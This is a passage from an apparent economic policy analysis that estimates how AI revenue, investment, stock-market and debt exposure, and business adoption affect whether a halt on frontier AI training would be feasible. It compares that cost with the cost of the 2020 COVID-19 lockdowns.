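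- **Last full year:** $4.59 billion, or about 0.015% of US GDP in 2025. Auditors normally check the annual accounts in a listing document but not the interim ones, so this is the only ratio of the three with an audited numerator.
- **Past twelve months:** about $35 billion, or 0.11% of GDP. This adds the nine months of 2026 to an estimated $2 billion for the last quarter of 2025. Multiplying the company's reported revenue per employee by its headcount gives almost the same total.
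- **Run rate:** four times the third quarter, or about $68 billion, which is 0.21% of GDP.

As a share of GDP, the run rate is about fourteen times the audited twelve-month figure, and both are correct. The twelve-month figure is the best one to compare with annual GDP. The run rate is a better guide to what customers would lose if a halt began tomorrow, provided they keep buying at the same pace.

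Accounting rules can also change reported revenue when sales stay the same. Suppose a customer buys access to a model through a cloud provider for $100 and the provider keeps $20. If the developer counts as the principal in the sale, it books $100 of revenue and $20 of costs. If it counts as an agent, it books only $80 of revenue. Before Anthropic's accounts appeared, Futurum expected this classification to determine how closely the company's booked revenue would match its announced run rates (*Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*).

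Adding up companies' AI revenue counts some of the money twice. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Much of that money goes to cloud providers, who report it as their own AI revenue. Adding all of it to Anthropic's revenue of $33.24 billion would give $52 billion, although Anthropic's customers paid only $33.24 billion. Counting sales to final customers once and leaving out payments between AI companies avoids this.

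Dividing AI revenue by GDP compares sales with value added, so even an accurate revenue total doesn't give the percentage of GDP that AI produces. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that a consumer's chatbot subscription counts directly toward GDP, while a car manufacturer's subscription is an input whose value appears only in the price of the cars. The ratio is still acceptable as a measure of scale, and Hulten's theorem uses it.

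CNA reports that Van Nieuwerburgh uses an estimate of about $100 billion a year for the two leading developers' combined revenue, or 0.3% of US GDP. OpenAI's part of that estimate does not come from a listing document, so the combined ratio is less reliable than Anthropic's alone. The research firm Exponential View measured revenue more broadly, putting generative AI revenue outside China at $175 billion a year, excluding chips and the extra advertising that AI brings in. InvestorPlace's *The AI Capex Bear Case Just Lost Its Best Argument* (2026) calls this 0.5% of US GDP, but the customers are spread over many countries. It is less than 0.2% of the GDP of the world outside China, which is roughly $100 trillion.

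### The revenue that would repay the investment

Van Nieuwerburgh's Brookings paper also estimates that the AI industry would need about $3.7 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to give investors the return they expect. Starting from $100 billion, revenue would have to grow by roughly 80% every year until then. According to Talking Points Memo, the Wall Street Journal calculated that the target equals 9% of US GDP, about what Americans spend on food and half of what they spend on health care.

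The required revenue of $3.7 trillion a year is about $20 billion for each of the 183 gigawatts of new capacity, or half of what a gigawatt costs to build. It is this high partly because computing equipment wears out or becomes obsolete quickly. The equipment in those data centers would cost about $5 trillion at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices. Replacing it every four years would cost $1.25 trillion a year, and replacing it every six years about $0.8 trillion. Extending its useful life from four years to six would therefore lower the required revenue by about 1% of GDP.

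Americans would not have to spend 9% of their own GDP on AI to meet the target, because foreign customers will pay for some of the services that American data centers sell. The target also depends on how much companies actually build. If they cancel a third of the projects, the revenue they need falls by about a third.

Some evidence suggests that the sums are less daunting. InvestorPlace reports that generative AI now brings in $1.32 for each dollar of depreciation on AI infrastructure, up from less than a dollar a year earlier. Carpinelli and colleagues calculated that a data center could earn back its cost in about a year at October 2025 rental prices. But covering depreciation is much easier than giving investors a return, and the one-year payback assumes that the machines are almost always busy and that customers pay list prices. Many of those customers are AI developers spending their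 investors' money, so high rents don't prove that final users will pay enough. Still, 80% annual growth is slow by recent standards. InvestorPlace puts current growth at about 35% a quarter, which would more than triple revenue in a year. It is much less clear whether AI revenue can grow 80% a year for six years, until it rivals food spending.

In 2026, hyperscaler capex is about 2.4% of US GDP and the revenue of the two leading developers is about 0.3%. A gap this wide means that investors are paying for future models and customers, and a training halt would take away much of that. The cost of a halt would therefore fall mainly on a small group of companies and lenders. In the earlier inequality, this concentration raises R, the weight for organized losers, more than C, the immediate cost.

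Contracts make this group larger. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, almost all for computing, which is 13 times its third-quarter run rate. If a halt stopped Anthropic from growing into those contracts, partners such as Amazon and Google would have to renegotiate or take losses, so they would have their own reasons to oppose it. However, the size of such commitments depends on which contracts one counts. Anthropic's first filing listed at least $265.6 billion in fixed or guaranteed commitments up to 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026), so comparing the two figures would suggest that commitments had tripled within days.

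The gap between AI investment and revenue could also make a halt easier. If the revenue never arrives, investors will lose much of their money anyway, and a halt would only bring the loss forward, though governments would still get the blame for the timing. A government that waited until after a crash would face weaker companies and have less construction to cancel, but voters might not accept another economic shock so soon.

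A narrowing gap between investment and revenue can mean different things. If it narrows because revenue catches up, more people are paying for AI and a full shutdown becomes more expensive. If it narrows because investment falls, a training halt would wipe out less spending. The signs in the second half of 2026 are mixed. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was almost 50% higher than its second-quarter revenue. Meta had negative free cash flow of $2.12 billion in the third quarter, yet raised its capex plan for the year to between $135 billion and $145 billion, as Observer reports. As technology shares fell in November, Mark Zandi of Moody's warned that AI revenue cannot keep paying for both infrastructure and shareholder returns (Pringle, 2026, *AI investors face a 'looming math problem,' warns top economist*). A tracker should therefore publish both the investment ratio and the revenue ratio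 each quarter, because the gap alone doesn't show which one moved.

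## Measuring how far markets, savings and credit depend on AI

Share prices reflect expected future profits, so a halt would cost investors money on the day a government announced it, even if few people used AI yet. Suppose investors value a company at $1 trillion, with $200 billion for products it already sells and $800 billion for models it has yet to train. A training halt would leave customers with the same service but could wipe out most of the $800 billion within hours. If investors thought a halt had a one in four chance, the company would lose about $200 billion in value while politicians were still debating it.

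Cuts to data-center construction take months to show up in statistics, but share prices can fall during a president's speech. Financial exposure therefore affects how soon people would feel the loss from a halt, as well as who would bear it.

### Shares and household wealth

The usual measure of market exposure is AI-linked firms' share of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. This share is the combined market value of the AI-linked firms in the index divided by the value of the whole index. Prices are available daily, and share counts come from companies' quarterly filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The index includes only shares that are available for public trading, so both totals should too.

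The hard part is deciding which firms are AI-linked. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, clearly is, but Amazon is harder to classify because it also has a large retail business. If a $3 trillion company gets a fifth of its profits from AI, counting it in full adds $3 trillion to the total, while counting only the AI part adds $600 billion. Companies don't report AI profits consistently, so the second method requires a lot of guesswork. A tracker could publish a narrow total and a broad one, and keep both lists of firms fixed between revisions.

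The ratio also excludes companies outside the index. Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion when it listed in November 2026, but it would not count until S&P added it. And if all stocks fell by 20%, the ratio would not change, although there would be a fifth less wealth for a halt to destroy, so the dollar value is worth recording too.

The Federal Reserve's quarterly Financial Accounts of the United States give the value of shares that households own directly and through mutual funds and pensions. In mid-2025, households had roughly $60 trillion of stocks, $130 trillion of financial assets and $180 trillion of net worth, so stocks were about 46% of financial assets but 33% of net worth. The record one-third of US wealth that Axios reported in 2026 is therefore probably the share held in all stocks. If AI-linked firms make up 40% of the market, they account for about 13% of household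 net worth.

On these figures, households would lose about $12 trillion if a halt halved the value of AI-linked shares. Economists often assume that people spend two to five cents less a year for each dollar of stock wealth they lose. At three cents, annual spending would fall by roughly $360 billion, or 1.1% of GDP, about as much as the direct loss from ending AI investment. The fall could be much smaller, because a training halt would not hurt all AI-linked firms equally. Nvidia would lose chip sales, while cloud companies would save some of the money they now spend on chips.

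Most of the stock market loss from a halt would fall on rich people. The wealthiest tenth of US families own roughly 85% of stock wealth, according to *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026). The Federal Reserve tracks this share in its Distributional Financial Accounts. Rich households tend to cut their spending less for each dollar they lose, so a halt would cost everyone else less, but they are also better placed to fight one.

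Both sets of accounts come out more than two months after the end of the quarter they cover, so the market fall of November 2026 will not show up in them until about March 2027.

### Debt and purchase commitments

Shareholders can lose money without anyone defaulting, but if borrowers can't repay their loans, the losses spread to lenders. Hindustan Times' *The Fed’s AI Puzzle* reports that tech companies, which once financed growth with their own cash, increasingly raise the money in bond and stock markets.

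Analysts can measure AI debt by issuance or by the amount outstanding. Issuance is the sum of new bonds and loans in a period, and most of the bonds appear in SEC filings. Outstanding debt is last period's total plus new borrowing minus repayments, which analysts can check against company balance sheets. If a company that owes $450 billion stops borrowing for a year and repays $50 billion, its issuance falls to zero but it still owes $400 billion. Outstanding debt better indicates how much lenders could lose in a halt, while issuance shows sooner whether they are still confident in the AI boom.

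Totals of AI debt from company filings are too high if they include bonds that a cloud company sold to pay for warehouses, and too low if they leave out private loans and separate financing vehicles. In 2025, for instance, a joint venture between Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl borrowed roughly $27 billion for a Louisiana data center, and that debt stayed off Meta's balance sheet. The borrower also matters, because Microsoft could repay its bonds after a halt, but CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out, might not.

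Buyers disclose long-term purchase commitments in the notes to their accounts. Sellers report the same contracts as "remaining performance obligations", meaning revenue they have yet to earn. Adding the two would count a $100 billion contract as $200 billion, so a tracker should use only the buyers' figures. It should also list guaranteed amounts separately, given how far Anthropic's two totals differed. Depending on the contract's terms, a government order might release both sides, so that the supplier would lose the sale and the buyer would owe nothing. Commitments are therefore better evidence of who would oppose a halt than of what it would cost.

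Some firms are exposed in several ways. NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* describes how Nvidia owns shares in AI companies such as Anthropic and lends them money, while they buy its chips. In a halt, Nvidia could lose a customer, a loan and an investment at the same time, and adding up each company's exposure separately would hide that.

### The market fall of November 2026

The S&P 500 reached a record high on October 6, 2026. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates in September, and investors were already worried that AI companies were overpriced and would struggle to borrow. The table lists four days from the weeks that followed:

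| Date | Event | Market moves |
|---|---|---|
| November 5 | Sell-off two days after the midterm elections | S&P 500 −4.4%, Nasdaq −5.5%, Nvidia −9.3% |
| November 20 | Day after Anthropic's listing | S&P 500 −3.7%, Nasdaq −5.3%, Nvidia −14%, Anthropic −8.5% |
| November 23 | Nvidia reinstates its chief executive, Jensen Huang | S&P 500 +4.7%, Nvidia +31.5% |
| November 25 | Rebound fades | Nasdaq 100 −0.6%, Nvidia −3.9% |

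The first fall is the closest thing so far to a market reaction to a halt. Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* linked it partly to the chance that newly elected Democrats would force pauses in data-center construction. Such a pause would be much milder than a halt. Fear of regulation also can't explain the whole fall, because the S&P 500 had just had its best day in three months on the first trading day after the vote.

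Huang resigned on November 12 after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China, an allegation Beijing denies. The S&P 500 fell that day and on each of the next six trading days. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on November 19 and they closed about 17% higher that day, but they had dropped to $88.91 by the evening of November 20. The S&P 500 also entered a "correction" on November 20, a fall of more than 10% from its high, according to The New Indian Express' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year*. Nearly all of the fall came after November 4, based on the index's closing values.

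NHPR reports that the tech-heavy Nasdaq lost 10% that week, its worst weekly loss since March 2020, while The New Indian Express reports that the loss was just short of that record.

Nvidia's 31.5% jump on November 23 added about $950 billion to its value, according to Mediafax's *Trump a câștigat până la 15 milioane de dolari din acțiunile Nvidia*. That implies the company was worth about $3 trillion the previous Friday. If the S&P 500 was worth roughly $60 trillion, Nvidia's rise accounts for about 1.6 points of the index's 4.7% gain. The other companies' gains suggest that investors saw more in the news than Nvidia getting its chief executive back, though some may have been buying after a steep fall.

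### Trump's part in Huang's return

Nvidia's board said on November 17 that it did not intend to reinstate Huang, but it reinstated him six days later (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid that stumbled*). In between, President Trump publicly called for Huang's return and, according to *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026), phoned into a board meeting on the evening of November 22 to argue for it. Trump told CNBC that he had "convinced" the directors, and his communications director told Mollman (2026, *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*) that Trump was "totally involved".

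Trump clearly intervened, but the claim that he changed the outcome comes mostly from him and his staff. Nvidia acknowledged only that input from senior officials had made the board confident that Huang posed no national security risk. The directors also had their own reason to reconsider, because Nvidia's shares had fallen more than 30% since the scandal began.

The market was one of Trump's main motives. Madhani and Rugaber report that he worried Huang's departure was driving down stocks and said the fall had helped him make his case. Allies had told him that Huang was "too big to fail", as Curi and colleagues put it. Trump also feared that a Chinese firm might hire Huang, resented seeing him lose his job over affairs, and distrusted the intelligence officials behind the spying claims. Huang had advised the White House and given money to Trump's ballroom project. Trump's own Nvidia holdings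 were worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025, although the White House says outside managers run them.

Officials' readiness to protect AI share prices is a sign of entrenchment, and in this case Trump pressed a private board partly to protect share prices, despite a security concern. But this was an easy test of that readiness, because reinstating a popular executive required little of the government and Trump did not believe the danger was serious. Leaders would consider a halt only if they thought the danger was grave. Politicians from both parties also attacked the intervention, and Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted to know which officials had given Nvidia the national security assurances.

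The fall in share prices also reduced the market value that a halt could destroy. By November 25, Nvidia was worth over $2 trillion less than at its October peak, according to *Stocks sink as Jensen Huang sugar high fades* (Bomey, 2026). If investors sold partly because they expected tougher regulation, share prices already reflected some of its expected cost.

A falling market can reduce the financial obstacle to a halt while making officials more protective of the value that remains. A single number combining market value and government responses would hide these opposing effects, so a tracker could report the dollar value of AI-linked shares each quarter and separately list what governments do when those shares fall.

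There is little sign yet that the market's fall hurt the wider economy. US consumer sentiment rose in November, though the survey began before the worst week. Bomey reports that the economy grew at an annualized rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, but that quarter ended before the market peaked.

### Is AI too big to fail?

The phrase "too big to fail" dates from earlier bank rescues and became famous in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, when governments bailed out banks because their collapse would have brought down others. The idea came up in AI in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government "backstop" could help pay for AI chips. A backstop is a promise to cover lenders' losses, which makes borrowing cheaper. She withdrew the remark within a day, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks,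 then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that the country had at least five major developers and that others would replace any that failed.

Sacks's argument applies when one company fails, but a halt would hit all five companies at once. Later that month he warned that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession. An official can therefore refuse to rescue any single firm and still think that stopping the whole industry would do too much damage to the economy.

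Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, raised the question again in September 2026, when he asked whether the US was moving toward "a too-big-to-fail AI ecosystem", according to CNA's *Fed's Schmid*. He was thinking of the whole network of firms and contracts, and he did not claim to know the answer. His worry was roughly how to understand what is inside that network, and the gaps in the debt data suggest that nobody outside the industry can yet tell him.

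Finance professors disagree about how far a crash would spread. In Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026), Loretta Mester of the University of Pennsylvania points to cloud companies' growing debt and to suppliers that fund their own customers. Darrell Duffie of Stanford thinks this financing makes the system more fragile. But Jonathan Parker of MIT argues that when chipmakers lend to chip buyers, more of the risk stays inside the industry and out of banks and pension funds. Campbell Harvey of Duke adds that Nvidia's lending is small compared with its cash flow, unlike that of the telecom suppliers that lent to their customers in 1999. John Cochrane of Stanford considers wars and financial crises, which hit many industries at once, more dangerous than a bad investment in a single industry.

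These arguments are weaker for a halt than for an ordinary crash. Nvidia's cash flow protects it if some customers fail while others keep buying, but a halt would cut its sales just as its borrowers stopped paying. Parker's point holds up better, since loans that stay inside the industry can't bring down a bank. But such loans also concentrate the losses on a few companies, which is a political drawback.

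Governments could weaken that opposition by guaranteeing some AI debt for as long as a halt lasted. Reliable figures for outstanding AI debt would let them estimate the cost, but such a guarantee would be the kind of backstop that the White House rejected in 2025.

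## Does economic size set a limit? The evidence of the COVID-19 lockdowns

In the spring of 2020, governments had to weigh money against a danger they took seriously, a choice Trump didn't face when he defended Nvidia's share price in 2026. They closed schools and workplaces to slow the spread of COVID-19. Some advocates of halting AI think these lockdowns prove that its economic size can't make a halt infeasible.

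Some argue that governments in 2020 accepted a loss of output several times larger than total current US investment in AI to contain a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Advanced AI might kill far more people. A government that believed this would accept a halt costing 1% or even 4% of GDP, so no share of GDP in that range could mark the point where the window closes. They add that opinion moved from doubt to action within weeks once the evidence was plain.

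*How to Pause the Economy and Avoid Ruin* (Goddard, 2020) cites a Wall Street Journal report that, before the COVID-19 lockdowns, governments had never tried to put large parts of their economies into an "induced coma" and then wake them. In the 1918 flu, authorities had mostly let business continue and accepted the deaths. Anyone who had used past behavior to estimate the most that governments would sacrifice would have guessed too low.

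### What governments gave up in 2020

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2020) estimated that real US GDP fell at an annual rate of 5.0% in the first quarter of 2020 and 31.4% in the second. Because these rates are scaled to a full year, they are larger than the actual declines of about 1.3% and 9.0%, which left output 10.2% below its level at the end of 2019. Later revisions made the fall somewhat smaller.

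Over 2020 as a whole, US GDP fell by 3.5% on the first official estimate and by a little over 2% on recent ones. Forecasters had expected growth of about 2%, so the shortfall was roughly 4%. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) also uses a figure of nearly 4%. The International Monetary Fund puts the fall in world output at about 3%.

AI investment inside the United States was about 0.8% of GDP in early 2026. The 31.4% fall in GDP in 2020 looks 39 times larger, but it is an annualized rate, so comparing the two directly would make the advocates' argument look stronger than it is. If the 0.8% had disappeared in a single quarter, official statistics would have shown GDP falling at an annual rate of about 3.2%, which makes the like-for-like ratio about ten to one.

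Governments also acted quickly. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) tracked five common measures, including school closures and limits on movement, in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Four of the five spread to about 80% of those countries within two weeks in March 2020. Of the 50 countries in *Timing, extent and outcomes of public health measures in the first wave*, 47 closed primary schools, but only half imposed a nationwide lockdown.

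US relief spending was larger than the loss of output. The first big relief law, the CARES Act of March 2020, cost about $2.2 trillion, or a tenth of annual GDP, and later laws brought the total to roughly $5 trillion. Americans' disposable income rose in 2020 even though the economy shrank. Voters accepted the lockdowns while the government was replacing much of their lost income, so the fall in GDP is a poor measure of the hardship they tolerated.

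### How much of the loss came from government orders

The advocates' argument depends on the claim that governments chose the economic loss, but much of that loss may have happened even without lockdowns. People who feared infection stayed home whether or not anyone ordered them to.

Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, separated the effect of stay-at-home orders from the effect of fear, using cellphone data on customer visits to 2.25 million US businesses between March 1 and May 16. They compared similar businesses in the same commuting zone, an area within which people travel to work, when only some were under an order. In the Quad Cities, for example, Moline and Rock Island, Illinois, had an order, while neighboring Davenport and Bettendorf, Iowa, did not. Fear of the virus should have been similar on both sides of the state line, so any difference in visits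 should reflect the order.

A simple comparison of places with and without lockdown orders, which ignored local fear of the virus, suggested that the orders cut visits to businesses by about half. When Goolsbee and Syverson compared only businesses in the same commuting zone and the same week, the estimate fell to a little over 7%. Total visits fell by 60 percentage points, and the orders explained only 7 of those points. Visits began to fall before most orders took effect, and fell further where more people had died of COVID-19. When governments lifted their orders, visits rose by only about 5%.

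Evidence from England supports the same conclusion. According to *The English Patient* (2020), later local lockdowns there caused little or no fall in spending, though local rules were generally milder than those of the national lockdown in March.

The data exclude manufacturing, where visits are a poor guide to output, as Chicago Booth notes. The border comparison also misses any effect that crossed the border. If the Illinois order persuaded people in Iowa that the virus was serious, Goolsbee and Syverson would have counted their caution as voluntary. Gupta and colleagues attributed 60% of the fall in employment to state policy. Goolsbee and Syverson cite this contrary estimate but object that the job losses may have started before the policies did.

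Accounts of the same research differ on what caused the loss. Jones writes in his paper that individuals limited their activity, while Stanford GSB (2026), describing his work, attributes the 4% loss to lockdowns and other public health measures.

The two estimates suggest that the orders cost roughly 0.5% to 2.4% of a year's GDP, out of a total loss of 4%. The low figure assumes the orders caused seven points out of 60, or about 12%, of the loss, and the high figure assumes they caused 60%. The table compares these figures with the estimated losses from a halt that ended all AI investment.

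| Loss in the United States | Share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|
| 2020, all causes | About 4% |
| 2020, orders only, if they caused 60% of the loss | About 2.4% |
| 2020, orders only, if they caused 12% of the loss | About 0.5% |
| Halt in 2026: lost AI investment, net of imports | About 0.4% |
| Halt in 2027: the same, on current forecasts | About 1.1% |
| Halt in 2027: the same, plus lower spending if AI-linked shares halved | About 2.2% |

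The conversion is crude because it applies shares estimated from visits and jobs in the spring to output over the whole year. On the high estimate, governments imposed a larger loss in 2020 than a halt would cause even in 2027. On the low estimate, they imposed about as much as losing today's AI investment would, and well under half of what a halt in 2027 might cost.

Advocates can reasonably reply that political feasibility depends on the loss leaders thought they were accepting, and in March 2020 leaders had no way to know that voluntary caution would cause most of the economic damage. Most people, including the orders' critics, blamed the orders for the slump, and governments imposed them anyway.

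Some of the economic loss during the COVID-19 lockdowns came from voluntary choices, since people were already avoiding restaurants when governors closed them. In a halt, AI companies and their customers would mostly want to carry on, unless a frightening accident had driven investors away first. The government would therefore cause nearly all of the loss, and those who lost money would know it was responsible.

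### What made the lockdowns possible

Leaders could see the danger of COVID-19 in daily death counts. Goolsbee and Syverson found that a rise in deaths within a county reduced visits there, and that the total rise in deaths could account for about half of the national decline in visits. AI has no comparable daily count, and an escaped AI agent may alarm experts without putting anyone in the hospital.

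Jones's calculations show that the economic loss people should accept to avoid a risk of death can be much larger than the loss they do accept. US agencies value an average life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. An earlier study that Jones co-wrote applied the same reasoning to COVID-19, with a mortality rate of 0.44%, and concluded that people would give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic. The United States lost about 4%. The comparison is loose, since the 4% loss gave only partial protection, but it suggests that the value of the lives at stake is a poor guide to how much loss leaders will tolerate.

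Jones then models how much to spend on making AI safer. If AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over a decade and spending could halve that risk, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year. He also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, where the risk was tiny or hard to reduce. These figures don't directly estimate the value of a halt, because Jones assumes that companies will develop AI, and a halt would also forgo whatever benefits better models might bring. In earlier work, he found that people might rationally accept quite large risks from AI if it also reduced deaths from other causes.

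Governments also copied one another. Sebhatu and colleagues modeled how quickly OECD countries adopted each measure and concluded that they moved faster when their neighbors had adopted it, after allowing for each country's own epidemic, health system and population. Stronger democracies moved more slowly but responded more to what nearby countries had done. Copying protects leaders when they are unsure what works, because they can defend an unproven policy by pointing to other countries that have adopted it, and opponents can accuse anyone who waits of negligence.

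The lockdowns are weaker evidence about whether economic size sets a limit because the dozens of governments that accepted large losses in the same fortnight did not each judge independently that the losses were worth it. But this also suggests that a halt to frontier AI could spread quickly once one or two large states had adopted it, and investment statistics would not show this in advance.

The measures were also supposed to be temporary, and they lost support as they dragged on. Large majorities of Americans backed the orders in April 2020, yet some states and counties had lifted theirs by mid-May. By late 2021, about half of the states had passed laws limiting the powers of public health officials. China kept much stricter controls for almost three years and abandoned them in December 2022, weeks after street protests. Beijing had other reasons, including a weak economy and a variant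 it could no longer contain. Still, even a government that faces no elections could not keep the policy going indefinitely.

### How a halt would differ

The 2020 lockdowns did the most harm to theaters, restaurants and their staff, who were numerous, mostly small and badly placed to organize while closed. A training halt would mainly hurt a few very large companies, their lenders and their shareholders. In the earlier inequality, a halt could have a lower C than the lockdowns and still fail because its R was higher.

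Some advocates reply that a training halt would disturb ordinary life far less than lockdowns did. Nobody would have to stay home or close a shop, and people could keep using existing models, so the fatigue that turned voters against lockdowns might never set in. This is a strong point about public support, but voters won't defend a policy very hard if few of them notice it, which leaves more room for the companies lobbying against it. The reply also fails for a full shutdown, because people would lose existing models too.

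Compensation for a halt would cost less than pandemic relief did but would be harder to justify. In 2020, governments sent money to most households, and few people objected to helping closed restaurants. A halt would require payments to far fewer recipients, some of them among the richest companies in the world. Payments to construction workers and smaller suppliers would be easier to defend. No relief program could cover lost stock market wealth, because the sums are too large and rich people own most of the shares.

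Lockdowns gave little advantage to places that stayed open. Goolsbee and Syverson checked whether customers crossed borders to avoid lockdown orders, and found that the average distance people traveled did not rise. AI development is much easier to move than local services such as haircuts. A company could train its next model abroad, and a rival country that ignored the halt could take the lead. In 2020 a government could lock down alone and still protect its own people, but a country that halted AI alone would remain exposed to dangerous models built elsewhere. A verified international agreement would remove most of this difference between lockdowns and an AI halt.

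A halt would probably also have to last longer than the lockdowns did. Lockdowns could end when infections fell, and later when vaccines arrived. A halt would have to last until researchers could show that more capable models were safe, and nobody knows when that will be or what would count as proof. Some critics expect a halt to become permanent, arguing that an agency created to prevent a technology gets no credit for allowing it, and they cite nuclear power as an example. Investors who believed them would treat even a temporary halt as indefinite.

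### What a pause might cost investors

In May 2026, the blog Bayesian Investor estimated how a pause would affect share prices, partly to predict how strong the opposition would be. In the blogger's scenario, job losses and alarming accidents persuade governments in late 2027 that AI is somewhat more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and an international agency enforces a two-year pause from the start of 2028. The pause covers data centers above a threshold, cuts spending on training by 90% and slows progress fivefold. After it ends, AI improves at half the rate it would have without regulation.

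In the central case, the S&P 500 falls by 27.8% at once, a loss of about $20 trillion, and is still down 17.6% a year later.

| Sector | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Frontier developers | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
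| Other companies in the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |

The blogger treats the fall in other companies' value as a brief overreaction and assumes they recover almost completely within a year. Nearly all of the loss remaining a year into the pause would therefore fall on AI companies and their shareholders. Hyperscalers lose the most money, $7.5 trillion, though chipmakers and AI developers lose a larger share of their value.

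The length of the pause makes little difference to the immediate fall in the index, which is 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year one. The assumptions that matter more are how much of the economy's growth depends on AI and how much of AI's near-term value needs new training runs. The index falls by 18.9% if both are low and by 35.9% if both are high.

This range looks narrow only because it comes from one model. The blogger assumes that, without a pause, investors in 2028 would expect AI revenue of about $200 trillion in 2040, which is more than the world economy produces today. The model also implies a loss of $840 trillion for the AI sector, more than eleven times the value of the index before the pause, so the 27.8% depends heavily on how the blogger scaled that number down. Investors with more modest expectations would lose less. The estimate also predates the market fall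 of November 2026, which may already have removed some of the value that a pause would wipe out.

If Americans owned all of the shares and cut their annual spending by three cents for each dollar lost, a $20 trillion fall would reduce spending by about $600 billion a year, or 1.8% of current GDP. The same calculation using the loss a year later gives about 1.2%. Foreigners own some of the shares, so both figures are probably too high.

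The S&P 500 fell by about a third in five weeks in early 2020, more than in the blogger's central case. It returned to a record high by August, after the Federal Reserve and Congress intervened. The fall did not stop governments from locking down, and most of it came before the first statewide orders. The blogger expects "medium-sized political pressures to weaken the pause" and expects voters worried about their jobs to push the other way. That seems a reasonable reading of the model, although the political forecast doesn't follow from share prices alone.

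### Which limits remain

The 2020 record is enough to reject a fixed ceiling on the share of GDP that a government will sacrifice. Leaders ordered measures that they expected to be extremely costly, in economies where earlier generations had refused to do so. The losses leaders will accept depend on the danger they perceive, so a rise in AI investment from 1% to 3% of GDP can't by itself make a halt infeasible. In several countries that locked down in 2020, GDP fell much further than in the United States, by about 9% in Italy, 10% in the United Kingdom and 11% in Spain, although the orders probably caused only part of each fall. The case is weaker for annual losses above that range, but the range doesn't mark a limit either.

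The length of a halt could still set a limit. If a halt cost 1.1% of GDP every year, its cumulative cost would exceed the total loss of 2020 during the fourth year. The annual cost should shrink as workers and capital move to other uses. But if AI would otherwise have sped up growth, the forgone income would grow each year. In the blogger's forecast, the gap in AI revenue doubles from $0.6 trillion in the first year of the pause to $1.2 trillion in the second.

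How easily people can replace a service could also limit governments' willingness to shut it down. Even the strictest lockdowns exempted food shops, hospitals and power stations, because people could not do without them for a week. Goolsbee and Syverson found that lockdown orders had little effect on total visits but moved customers from nonessential businesses to essential ones. Governments gave up a great deal of output in 2020, but people could postpone or replace almost all of it. A halt to training would not disrupt essential services, but a full shutdown of frontier models might, depending on how far hospitals and power grids had come to rely on them.

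The lockdowns provide less evidence about organized resistance than about any other limit, because the businesses that lost most had little power to block them and soon received relief. No government in 2020 had to shut down its most valuable companies for years, against their will, while a rival looked for a chance to gain an advantage.

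## Measuring adoption by businesses and governments

People could postpone or replace most of what they gave up in 2020. Whether they could do the same in a full shutdown of frontier AI depends on how they use it. The usual evidence for that is the adoption rate, the share of organizations that use AI. In the autumn of 2026, published rates for American businesses ranged from about 25% to 57% because the methods differed. None of these methods measures how badly an organization would cope without AI.

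### The Census Bureau's two series

The main US source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, published every two weeks. The Bureau divides 1.2 million businesses into groups of 200,000 and surveys each group every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Businesses report whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months.

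Until late 2025 the survey asked about AI use "in producing goods or services". On that wording, adoption rose from 3.7% of firms in September 2023 to about 10% in September 2025. EIG, a Washington think tank, points out that the question missed firms that used AI for marketing, accounts or new product ideas but not in production. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* adds that software companies could not easily tell whether the question applied to them. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, publishes a rival measure.

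In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in "any business function", and the initial rate was 17.3%. TechInformed puts the rate at 22% in July 2026, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026) puts it at 24.6% in the survey covering September 21 to October 4.

Joining the two series makes adoption appear to rise by more than seven points in two months, more than it had risen in the previous two years. Adoption had been rising by about a quarter of a point a month, so nearly all of the jump came from the new wording.

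Multiplying the old figures by 1.7 doesn't make them comparable with the new ones either, because the new wording affected some firms more than others. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the old question gave a rate of about 13% in September 2025. The new one gave 37% in spring 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate for these large firms almost tripled, while the rate for all firms at most doubled. Large firms probably have more of the back-office departments that the old question left out.

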